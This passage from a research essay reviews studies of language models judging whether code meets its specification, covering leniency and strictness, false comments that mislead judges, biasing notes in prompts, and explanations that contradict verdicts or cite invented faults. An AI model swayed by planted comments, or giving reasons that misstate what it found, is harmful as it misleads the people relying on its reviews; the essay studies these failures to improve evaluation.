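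State descriptions also add text, but they made some judges more lenient. For Llama 3.1 70B on CoCoClaNeL, HoarePrompt's comments raised d′ from about 0.4 to 0.75 compared with the step-by-step prompt, and c from 0.2 to 0.9. By these measures, Llama became somewhat better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones and much more lenient.

### A test with only correct programs

An earlier study, Jin and Chen's *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), could not separate a judge's strictness from its skill because it showed the judges only correct programs. It used the same three collections and scored each judge by the share of programs it accepted, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

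GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, but 11.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. F was therefore 0.89 with the longer prompt, but H is unknown because the test included no faulty programs. If GPT-4o would also have rejected 89% of faulty programs, its d′ was 0 and its verdicts gave no information about correctness. If it would have rejected 99.9% of them, its d′ was about 1.9, and a more lenient prompt might have made its verdicts useful.

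The same limitation affects the study's remedy, a behavioural-comparison prompt. The model first summarises what the program should do, then describes what the code actually does, and finally compares the two point by point. This resembles HoarePrompt in a single query, without separate descriptions for each block of code. These are the shares of correct programs accepted with the direct prompt and with the behavioural comparison:

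| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% → 85.4% | 63.7% → 68.9% | 62.5% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% → 73.8% | 66.5% → 62.5% | 72.5% → 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% → 78.0% | 56.9% → 62.7% | 80.0% → 82.5% |

Acceptance rose in seven of the nine comparisons. A second prompt, which had the model list the program's obligations and check each one, gave less consistent results and lowered GPT-4o's score on MBPP from 63.7% to 48.3%. Either prompt might have improved the judges' understanding or only made them more lenient. The 2026 study added the faulty programs needed to tell which, but did not test either prompt on them.

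The two studies also report different baselines for GPT-4o. With the direct prompt, it rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in 2025 and 26.2% in 2026. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the wording of the prompts may have differed. The 21-point gap between two nearly identical tests is as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to prompts.

### Violations that judges miss

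Bayer and colleagues gave their judges a C program and a precisely defined property, and asked whether the property held on every possible run. They took 500 tasks from the SV-COMP competition, 100 for each of five properties, and balanced them so that half the programs violated the property. They removed all comments because comments can reveal the answer. The median program has 56 lines and the longest has 398.

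In one run of all 14 models, the judges missed 1,069 violations (about 31% of the programs with a violation) and raised 148 false alarms (about 4% of the programs without one). Six models from the Mistral and Qwen families account for nearly three quarters of the misses. The table shows average accuracy over four runs for some of the models.

| Judge | Property holds | Property violated | Violated, 101–400 lines |
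|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 84.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 56.9% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8% | 50.2% | 12.5% |

The models missed more violations in longer programs, but most stayed accurate on long programs where the property held. In programs of more than 100 lines, Mistral Large 3 caught only one in eight violations but accepted 98.5% of the correct programs. Qwen3-32B caught 90% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32% in those of 101 to 200 lines, where Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78%. Only about 48 of the programs with violations have more than 100 lines, so these figures are rough, but the decline appears in nearly all the models.

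One explanation is that a violation needs only one bad run. A judge that accepts whenever it finds nothing wrong will accept more faulty programs as the number of places to look grows, while a correct program has no violation to overlook. The reasons for the misses fit this explanation fairly well:

| Reason for the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| The model did not consider the input or path that causes the violation | 44% |
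| It found the problem but dismissed it | 27% |
| It made an error of logic or arithmetic | 19% |
| It confused "this can happen" with "this must happen" | 8% |
| It gave only a superficial analysis | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the misses into these categories, and people reviewed only some of the answers, so the shares are approximate.

One program illustrates the second reason. In it, a call writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. Devstral 2 worked out both sizes correctly but accepted the program because the extra byte would still fall within the stack (the memory for local variables) and would not cause a crash. That may be true in practice, but the property forbids any access outside the structure.

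Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a logical error and accepted a program that can run forever. The program's loop continues while i and j are both positive. If i is smaller, the loop swaps them. If i is larger, it sets j to i. If they are equal, it subtracts 1 from i. Starting from i = 4 and j = 5, (i, j) becomes (5, 4), then (5, 5), then (4, 5) again. Claude noticed that i repeatedly decreases and concluded that it must eventually reach zero, but overlooked that the swap raises it again. Half of the 14 models made a mistake on this program.

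The models did not all err in the same direction on every property. On termination, GPT-OSS 120B caught every violation but wrongly rejected 23.5% of the programs that terminate.

### Training a model on bug traces

Bayer and colleagues then tried to reduce the misses by training Qwen3-8B on symbolic traces. They ran Soteria, a tool that produces such traces, on open-source C files unrelated to the test. Of about 34,000 usable traces, they kept the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that an error occurs on every feasible input. Training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

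The training interacted with hidden reasoning, which the researchers could switch on or off.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Property holds | Property violated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no hidden reasoning | 90.7% | 49.4% | 70.1% |
| Original, hidden reasoning | 85.4% | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| Trained, no hidden reasoning | 80.0% | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| Trained, hidden reasoning | 78.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

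Without hidden reasoning, the trained model caught more violations but raised so many more false alarms that its average score fell. It seems to have become stricter without becoming more skilled. With hidden reasoning, it caught 17.9 points more violations than the original model did without it, but apparently lost 12.7 points on the correct programs.

That loss came from unreadable answers. The trained model used up its output limit before reaching a verdict on 13.4% of tasks, compared with 1.6% for the original model without hidden reasoning, and Bayer and colleagues counted these answers as wrong. The rate was similar for programs where the property held (14.1%) and where it did not (12.7%). Among readable answers only, the trained model was right on 90.8% of the correct programs and 77.1% of the violations, compared with 91.2% and 50.8% for the original. False alarms therefore stayed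 at about 9% while misses fell by more than half, which is a gain in skill.

The second count may be too high, because the model probably ran out of output space on harder programs. Tripling the output limit raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points and still left at least 10% of tasks without a verdict. The true gain in skill is probably between the two counts.

The choice of traces mattered. Without hidden reasoning, a model trained on all the traces caught 39.9% of violations, and one trained on the C files without their traces caught 40.2%, both less than an untrained model caught. Putting two example traces into the untrained model's prompt lowered the share it caught to 41.1%. The model trained on traces rewritten in ordinary language did worst, with an overall accuracy of 25.2%, but 62% of its answers were unreadable, so the result is weak evidence about whether it learned anything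 useful about code from those traces.

### Which explanations fit the data

The studies differ in at least six ways that could explain why one found too many rejections and the other too many acceptances. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both, we can check the **choice of models** first. The formulas for d′ and c give these results, using the yes-or-no prompt for the Python tasks:

| Test | False rejections | False acceptances | d′ | c |
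|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.2% | 2.4% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| QuixBugs | 40.0% | 5.0% | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| MBPP | 58.5% | 6.6% | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| C programs | 5.1% | 15.8% | 2.6 | +0.3 |

Claude separated faulty from correct programs about equally well on HumanEval and on the C programs, but it leaned towards rejection on one and acceptance on the other. The use of different models therefore cannot explain the reversal, although it affects the totals.

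**Program length** can explain part of the gap. HumanEval and MBPP functions are short, and the models missed far fewer violations in short C programs than in long ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards acceptance even on short programs. Going by the published averages, it missed about 12% of violations in C programs of up to 100 lines and raised false alarms on 4 or 5% of the correct ones.

Jin and Chen directly tested the effect of asking for a fix by changing the prompt but not the programs. On HumanEval, all five judges were stricter when the prompt asked for a fix than when it asked only for a yes-or-no answer. But every judge already made many more false rejections than false acceptances with the yes-or-no prompt, so asking for a fix enlarged an existing difference.

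The Python judges may have accepted so few faulty programs because the bugs were planted. A deliberate change to a tidy textbook solution is probably easier to notice than a real mistake. On CoCoClaNeL, whose bugs are mistakes people made in contests, judges using the step-by-step prompt accepted between 32% and 53% of the faulty programs. However, each judge saw one program at a time, so the kind of bug cannot have changed how often it rejected correct programs, and planted bugs explain at most half of the reversal.

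*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested a judge on naturally occurring mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications for Codeforces problems and then judged whether they matched the problem descriptions. It accepted 49 of the 191 wrong specifications (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 right ones (8%). The judge leaned towards acceptance even though the requirements were in ordinary language. However, it was judging specifications instead of programs, and it may have been more lenient because the specifications were its own.

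An **informal requirement** gives a judge more to misread than a formal property does. Invented or misread requirements account for 26% of the reasons for false rejections that Jin and Chen collected. If that share applied to Claude, removing all such cases would lower its false rejection rate on HumanEval from 26% to about 19%, still well above the 5% on C programs. Judges also misread formal properties, which caused 19% of the false alarms on C programs. The wider scope of an informal requirement may matter more, since any flaw in a program's logic can break it, while many flaws don't violate a formal property such as the absence of integer overflow.

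The wording of the question may help explain the difference. Bayer and colleagues told the models to answer "OKAY" if the code satisfied the property in question, even if it had other problems. That was necessary for a fair test, but it may also have encouraged the models to dismiss a real violation. Jin and Chen told the judge that it was a senior engineer specialising in code review.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how much wording alone can do. They gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with security vulnerabilities and 435 harmless counterparts. One prompt asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and the other asked it to identify potential violations of them. The second wording had these effects:

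| Judge | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 points | +23.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | +11.5 points | +13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 | +29.7 points | +25.7 points |

Both rates rose for all eight models. Mentioning consequences had a similar effect. Telling the models that recognising safe code avoids delays lowered the share of vulnerabilities they caught by an average of 25 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. Warning them about security breaches left that share about the same.

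The change in Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms is about as large as the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rates on HumanEval and on the C programs, so wording could account for a difference of that size. But Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, and wording may affect a judge less when it has room to reason and a clearer task.

The two studies therefore rule out the choice of models as the cause of the reversal and show that neither program length nor asking for a fix is enough to cause it. They can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the kind of requirement, because each study used only one combination of the two. They also differ in language and in whether the judge reasoned before its verdict. A controlled experiment would use the same short programs throughout. Half of the prompts would give the judge a requirement in ordinary language,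 and half would give a formal condition with the same meaning. Within each half, some prompts would ask the judge to verify the program and others would ask it to find faults.

### Which mistake costs more

Neither leaning is always wrong. Suppose a share s of the programs is faulty, and one false acceptance costs as much as A false rejections. A stricter prompt or judge is worth using if the false acceptances it prevents cost more than the false rejections it adds:

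s × (fall in false acceptance rate) × A > (1 − s) × (rise in false rejection rate)

On HumanEval, with 164 correct and 164 incorrect programs, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix prevented 4 false acceptances but added 77 false rejections. If a share s of the programs being judged is incorrect, and one false acceptance is as bad as A false rejections, the longer prompt is better only when A is greater than 19.25 × (1 − s)/s.

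The choice is less extreme for the C programs. Mistral Large 3 rejected 2.2% of the correct programs and accepted 49.8% of the faulty ones, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B rejected 15.2% and accepted 15.9%. The next table shows how many times worse a false acceptance must be than a false rejection for the stricter option to be better.

| Share of faulty programs | GPT-4o with the longer prompt | GPT-OSS 20B instead of Mistral Large 3 |
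|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,906 | 38 |
| 10% | 173 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.04 |

If 10% of the programs are faulty and a missed bug is as bad as 20 needless investigations, GPT-OSS 20B is the better judge of C programs, but the longer prompt for GPT-4o is not worth using. The GPT-4o column is based on only four false acceptances, so its figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

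Rejections also become less reliable when faults are rare, as the earlier calculation for Llama and Qwen showed. Even Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge of the C programs, would be right in only about 35% of its rejections if 1% of programs had a violation.

SV-COMP's scoring penalizes wrong answers more than it rewards correct ones. According to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, a tool gains 2 points for correctly reporting that a program terminates and loses 32 if the program can run forever. It gains 1 point for correctly reporting that a program can run forever, if it also supplies a valid proof, and loses 16 if the program always terminates. "Unknown" scores 0. By the earlier rule for answering "unsure", a judge should report termination only if it is more than 94% sure.

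The researchers tested this scoring on language models by asking each model every question ten times and recording "unknown" unless all its definite answers agreed. Compared with using a single answer, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 2,737 to 3,448 out of a possible 4,079, although its F1 for terminating programs fell from 0.98 to 0.94 because F1 counts "unknown" as a mistake. Qwen3's score rose from 225 to 2,895. GPT-4o's single answers scored −5,145, which is worse than if it had answered "unknown" every time, and its score rose to 546.

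## What happens when the added text is wrong?

A false comment can lead a judge to accept an incorrect program or reject a correct one. Suppose a program must find the smallest difference between two neighbouring elements in a list of at least two integers.

```python
def closest(xs):
    min_diff = abs(xs[1] - xs[0])
    for i in range(2, len(xs)):
        min_diff = min(min_diff, abs(xs[i] - xs[0]))
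    # min_diff is the smallest difference between
    # any two consecutive elements of xs
    return min_diff
```

The program compares every element with the first one, so for `[1, 5, 6]` it returns 4 instead of 1. The comment is the false description that Qwen2.5-72B gave of a similar loop. This description matches the requirement, so a judge that relies on it will accept the program.

The next program must return the position of the last element equal to `target`, or −1 if there is none.

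```python
def last_index(xs, target):
    pos = -1
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == target:
            pos = i
    # pos is the index of the first element equal
    # to target, or -1 if there is none
    return pos
```

This program is correct and returns 2 for the list `[4, 7, 4]` and the target 4. Many search loops stop at the first match, so a model could easily write this false comment. A judge that relied on the comment would reject the program.

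HoarePrompt also uses each description as the precondition for the next piece of code, so an error can spread. Suppose a longer program continued with `rest = xs[pos + 1:]`. `rest` never contains the target, but a model working from the false description would conclude that it might, and that a branch starting with `if target in rest` could therefore run. The later Hoare triples would all be valid because the model's reasoning after the first mistake would be sound. Somebody checking the triples one at a time would find only one false triple, even though several comments were wrong.

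### How errors build up

If each of n descriptions in a chain is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. Loops make n grow quickly. For a loop with a simple body, HoarePrompt describes the state at the start and end of three passes and after the loop, which makes 7 descriptions. If the body is another such loop, the total is 3 × (1 + 7) + 1 = 25. A third level brings the total to 79.

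| Loops | Descriptions | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loop | 7 | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| Two nested loops | 25 | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| Three nested loops | 79 | 2% | 45% | 92% |

The average loop depth in CoCoClaNeL is 1.29, so the first two rows matter most. Bouras and colleagues don't report how often the descriptions were true, so we don't know which column is closest.

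The independence assumption is rough because errors tend to cluster in difficult programs. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of programs and describes each step of the rest correctly with probability 0.9. Its average p is still 0.99, but it gets all 25 descriptions right for about 91% of programs, compared with 78% in the table. Steps also differ in difficulty, since generalising from three passes is much harder than describing `x = 5`.

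Errors also don't always affect the verdict. When the model summarises a loop, it is given the code again and may correct an earlier mistake. The judge is given only some of the descriptions and can compare them with the code. The formula therefore estimates how often the whole chain is true, which can differ from the judge's accuracy.

### What went wrong in HoarePrompt

Bouras and colleagues examined HoarePrompt's wrong verdicts by hand and sorted the causes into seven kinds. They don't give percentages for these kinds, as they do for the test-based method's mistakes, so we can't tell which was most common. They also give few examples, so most of the examples below are mine.

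Some descriptions missed an edge case. For the faulty `largest`, a model might write "`best` is the largest element of `xs`". This is true for any list with a non-negative number but false for a list of only negative numbers, where the program fails. Bouras and colleagues found that such omissions made the judge too likely to rate programs as correct.

Other descriptions were too simple. For example, a program that should only count pairs of elements at different positions might also pair each element with itself. The comment "`count` is the number of pairs with an even sum" hides this error, and because it isn't clearly false, checking it against the code might not help.

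The model also generalised wrongly from the passes through a loop, as it could with the shop that charges half price after three items. In code with many loops, it made mistakes about reused variable names, which Python makes easy:

```python
total = 0
for i in range(4):
    for i in range(2):
        pass
    total += i
```

The inner loop overwrites `i`, leaving it at 1 each time, so `total` ends at 4. A model that treated the inner and outer `i` as separate variables would add 0, 1, 2 and 3 and get 6.

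More rarely, the judge may reject a correct program that uses an unexpected algorithm if the comments don't make clear why the algorithm works. But comments can also prevent this mistake. In one published example, the judge rejected a correct program under the plain prompt because it misread the expression `min(a[i], b[i])`. It accepted the program when comments explained that the code was storing the lowest cost at each position.

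Besides errors across function boundaries, there is one other kind, which Bouras and colleagues call "semantic trust bias". The judge accepted the code because it looked like a solution to the problem, and ignored a comment that contradicted this. Better comments wouldn't fix this, since the comment already exposed the bug. Telling the judge to rely more on comments might, but it would also make false comments more harmful.

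### Misleading comments in CodeCrash

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much false comments affect a model's reading of code. They gave models 1,279 questions, each with a short Python function and an input, and asked for the output. The questions came from LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, a collection of small synthetic functions.

The researchers first removed any existing comments, then added two kinds of false ones, both written by GPT-4o. False descriptions are general statements, which the researchers checked by hand and attached to loops, assignments, returns and other parts of the code. For example, one comment calls a working loop "redundant and unnecessary". False hints are plausible but wrong claims about the result, such as "The return value is 3". The hints are closer to HoarePrompt's likely errors because they are specific and believable.

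Across 17 models that answered immediately, accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points with false descriptions and 11.1 with false hints. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses to 11.0 and 4.6 points. All four of HoarePrompt's main judges took part. These are their results with step-by-step reasoning, along with those of two stronger models:

| Model | Accuracy without comments | Loss from false descriptions | Loss from false hints |
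|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 12.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.8% | 16.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 5.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.4% | 16.1 points | 4.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 4.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.0% | 4.5 points | 6.8 points |

The paper's headline losses are larger, at 23.2% without step-by-step reasoning and 13.8% with it. These are relative losses, and they seem to include the effects of changes to the code itself, such as meaningless variable names and code that never runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Lam and colleagues gave those changes half the weight in a nearly identical average.

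A model that resisted one kind of false comment did not always resist the other. On LiveCodeBench, without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points from false descriptions and 32 from false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 from false descriptions and 13 from false hints.

Claude made one of its mistakes after tracing the code correctly. The function finds the length of the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise by 1 and fall by 1. For `[2, 3, 4, 3, 4]`, the answer is 4, because the last four numbers form such a stretch. Claude traced the loops and recorded that `ans` had reached 4, but then wrote that the final value was 3, the number in a false comment beside the `return` line. Without the comment, it answered 4.

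GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a function that builds a dictionary. It worked out the right contents, then answered that the dictionary was empty, matching a false comment. It never mentioned the comments in its reasoning, so a reader would have had trouble finding the source of the error.

### Reasoning models and warnings

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering. Without false comments, all of them scored at least 98% on LiveCodeBench. These are the points they lost there:

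| Model | False descriptions | False hints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 5.6 | 28.4 |

More reasoning helped o3-mini with false descriptions but made it worse with false hints. Some of its replies reached the 20,000-token limit, but this can't explain the whole 28-point loss. Replies to questions with false hints averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of them can have reached the limit. At least 9 of the 28 points must therefore come from wrong answers that o3-mini finished writing.

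DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B mostly ignored the hints but used about two to three times as many tokens. On 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues describe one case in their slides. The model found the right answer, −1, then reached a comment giving 12. It kept trying to reconcile the two and eventually repeated "Hmm" thousands of times. If a judge has a token limit, a false comment could therefore prevent it from giving a verdict, as well as lead it to a wrong one.

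One possible defence is to tell the model to ignore comments. Lam and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench with three models. The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step, it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on code with false descriptions from 70% to 82%, still below the 92% it reached without comments, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gained less than 2 points. Telling a judge that HoarePrompt's comments are inferences may therefore not be enough to protect it from false ones.

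False comments can also raise a score. In another task, models had to find any input that would produce a given output. When they answered without step-by-step reasoning, false comments raised their average accuracy by about 2 points. In one case, GPT-4o read false comments that most operations had no effect, so it chose an input that avoided them all, and that input was correct.

These results concern output prediction, where the model is given a particular input and doesn't need to know what the program is for. The newest models tested, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, date from early 2025. Current models are much stronger and may lose less, so I would treat these losses as an upper estimate for them, though not a very reliable one.

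### Irrelevant notes about a program

Text can influence a judge even when it makes no claim about the program's variables. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on the pairs of correct and faulty answers in CodeJudgeBench. They left the answers unchanged but added a note to the prompt that described them differently, for example calling the first "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second an unrefined draft. They ran each test twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second.

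These are the shares of correct choices between two solutions to a programming problem. Each note in the table describes the first solution.

| Judge | Note | Correct first | Correct second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | none | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
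| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first solution about 92% of the time, whether or not that solution was correct. But this judge was close to guessing even without a note, so it had little else to base its choice on. Qwen3-4B was better at the task, and the notes moved its choices by roughly 5 to 10 points. The first two notes hardly changed its average accuracy, so they changed its preference for the first solution without making it better or worse at recognising correct code. Its figures are less certain because it gave a readable answer on only about 44% of inputs.

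Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct answer first. The "refined revision" note raised its accuracy on programming solutions from 80.0% to 89.2%. Without the reverse test, we can't tell whether the model judged better or just chose the first solution more often. But when the model had to choose the correct one of two software tests, a note saying that the first answer had "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

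HoarePrompt's comments might have a similar effect, because a program with a tidy explanation after every loop looks as if somebody has already checked it. That could partly explain why Llama 3.1 70B became more lenient when programs had comments.

### Separating the content from its effect as text

Four control experiments could show whether a judge uses the execution states or just responds to the added text. Each would keep the program, requirement and prompt the same and change only the comments.

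The first control uses verified descriptions. For the faulty `largest`, the description "`best` is the largest of 0 and the elements of `xs`" becomes the check `best == max([0] + xs)`, which a computer can run on thousands of lists. Such checks would catch most false descriptions, but passing them doesn't prove a description true for every list. A formal tool could prove some of those that pass. If verified descriptions helped much more than HoarePrompt's, the main problem would be the quality of its descriptions.

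The second uses deliberately false descriptions. These need to include both comments that hide bugs in faulty programs and comments that report nonexistent bugs in correct ones. With only one kind, a judge that had just become stricter or more lenient could seem to be resisting or following the comments.

In the third, the comments come from a different program. CoCoClaNeL allows an especially useful form of this because it contains faulty programs and their authors' corrected versions. Researchers could swap the comments within each pair, adjusting only their positions. The faulty `largest` would then have the comment "`best` is the largest element of `xs`", and the corrected version would have the one that mentions 0. Most of the other comments would still be true, so the judge would have little reason to dismiss them all.

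The last control uses comments of equal length with no useful content, such as "this point comes after the loop that begins on line 3". If these raised the acceptance rate as much as real descriptions did, the increase would not be due to the states.

The three possible explanations predict different results compared with plain code:

| Comments | The judge uses the states and checks them | The judge trusts the comments | The judge reacts only to the presence of comments |
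|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | more accurate | more accurate | more lenient or stricter |
| Deliberately false | little change | much less accurate | same shift |
| Exchanged within a pair | little change | less accurate, often reversing the two verdicts | same shift |
| No useful content | little change | little change | same shift |

A real judge will probably show a mixture of these patterns, and researchers could tell them apart only by measuring acceptance rates separately for correct and faulty programs.

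Bouras and colleagues report none of these controls. Every version of HoarePrompt they compared used unverified descriptions written by a model. Lam and colleagues ran the second control, but for output prediction instead of verdicts. The notes in *Bias in the Loop* come closest to the fourth control, but most of them praise or criticise an answer, so they aren't neutral. The earlier experiment in which a judge saw recorded traces resembles the first control, but it apparently had only 26 problems.

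Most of these controls would take little compute. HoarePrompt uses nearly all of its tokens to write the descriptions, and once those exist, swapping them or replacing them with empty comments requires only one new verdict per program and run.

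## Does a correct verdict show that the model followed the execution?

A judge can reach a correct verdict by guessing or by rejecting every program. A more capable judge can also reject a faulty program for a bug the program does not have. Suppose a program must return the length of the longest run of consecutive equal elements in a non-empty list.

```python
def longest_run(xs):
    best = 1
    run = 1
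    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == xs[i - 1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

The function updates `best` only when a different element ends a run, so it ignores a run that reaches the end of the list. For `[5, 7, 7, 7]`, it returns 1 instead of 3. One judge might reject the function for this reason, while another might reject it on the mistaken grounds that the loop skips the first element by starting at index 1, so that `[4, 4, 9]` gives 1. The loop compares each element with the one before it, and `[4, 4, 9]` correctly gives 2. A programmer who believed the second judge and started the loop at index 0 would keep the old bug and add a new one, because Python reads `xs[-1]` as the last element. The function would then return 2 for `[4, 9, 4]` instead of 1.

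Both judges get full marks for their verdicts. The error rates give a rough idea of how common the second kind of rejection is. Suppose a judge recognises the real bug in a share r of faulty programs, and in the rest it invents a fault as often as it does in correct programs. If it rejects a share H of faulty programs and F of correct ones, then

H = r + (1 − r)F, so r = (H − F) / (1 − F)

When Llama 3.1 8B had to give an explanation and a fix, it rejected 93.9% of the faulty HumanEval programs and 84.1% of the correct ones. These rates give r = 0.62, which would mean that about a third of its correct rejections rested on an invented fault. The assumption behind this estimate is crude, so reading what the judges wrote is a better check.

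### Reasons behind correct rejections

Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the judges' explanations with the known bugs. For each correct rejection, GPT-4o checked whether the explanation matched the symptom, such as a wrong output or a crash, and the type of bug, such as a missing step or a wrong value. The symptom matched in 91 to 100% of cases. This is weak evidence of understanding, because most faulty programs give a wrong output and a judge can mention that without finding the cause. The bug type matched less often:

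| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% |

These figures partly understate how well the judge identifies bugs, as the published example of a mismatch shows. A program that counts the digits of n has the loop condition `n != 12` where it needs `n != 0`. The judge found the real defect, quoting this condition and explaining that the loop should continue until n is 0. Its answer counts as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark labels it a misused value.

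The same explanation also contains a mistake that neither comparison was designed to catch. According to the explanation, the loop stops too early on each of three inputs. If the program removes the last digit on every pass, as digit counters normally do, this is true for 12345, which shrinks to 12. But 11223305 eventually shrinks to 112, 11, 1 and then 0, where it stays. It never equals 12, so the loop runs forever, as it does for 4123459. The judge therefore found the faulty line without working out what the program does on two of its three examples.

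Some explanations did not support the verdict. When the prompt also asked for a fix, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 89 explanations that contradicted its verdict or left it unclear, out of about 1,030 MBPP programs in this test. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected a program and then described it as correct, while in 88% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, the model accepted a program and then described a fault. Since these models had to give the verdict first, a contradiction may mean that the model reached a different conclusion while explaining.

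Newer models seem to do better. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested judges on programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They planted defects, such as reversed signs, in 32 working programs. Including versions with altered comments or variable names, there were 128 faulty programs. Two Gemini models first read each program and could then run experiments on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the reasons they gave with the actual changes to the code.

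| Judge, with more reasoning | Faulty programs rejected, out of 128 | Right rejections that missed every real defect | Right rejections with a false claim about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 | 31% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 124 | 0% | 3.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash are almost equally accurate in their verdicts on faulty programs. If we count only rejections that name a real defect, Gemini 2.5 Flash's total drops to about 83, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's stays at 124. A human expert checked 20 of the judges' explanations and agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 about whether they named a real defect.

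Running the code did not always reveal the cause of a failure. In one program with a reversed sign, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the simulation, got invalid numbers, and attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, but that calculation was the same in the working version.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) also found that correct verdicts mostly had sound reasons, here for hardware designs written as code. Of 1,309 correct detections of faulty designs, 94% cited the real defect. The strongest reviewers gave the right reason for most of their correct verdicts, but some weaker reviewers rejected nearly every design and cited defects that did not exist.

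The results for security bugs are less encouraging. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), Hu, Ahir and colleagues tested four models on 64 pairs of functions. Each pair contained a function with a use-after-free bug, in which a program uses memory it has already released, and a repaired version of the same function. The models called both versions vulnerable in 33 to 58% of pairs. In those pairs, the correct verdict on the vulnerable version did not show that the model could tell the bug from the repair.

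In one example, a comment describes a call to `cache_remove` as removing an entry, but the call only takes the entry out of an index and does not release its memory. A model inferred from the comment that the call released the memory, and reported a use-after-free on the next line. The program does have a use-after-free, but it comes later, when the code releases the entry and then prints its name. A misleading comment can therefore lead a model to the correct verdict, and a test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success.

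The published audit does not clearly support the abstract's statement that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In the audit, 19 to 34% of replies contained unverifiable claims, and the 61% error rate applies only to outside facts cited by Claude Sonnet 5.

### Right outputs with wrong states

The digit counter suggests testing a model more directly, by asking it about the values during a run. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected about four working programs for each of 60 programming problems. Eight models predicted the programs' outputs and answered 243 questions about intermediate values, such as what a variable holds after the second pass through a loop. The correct answers came from recorded runs.

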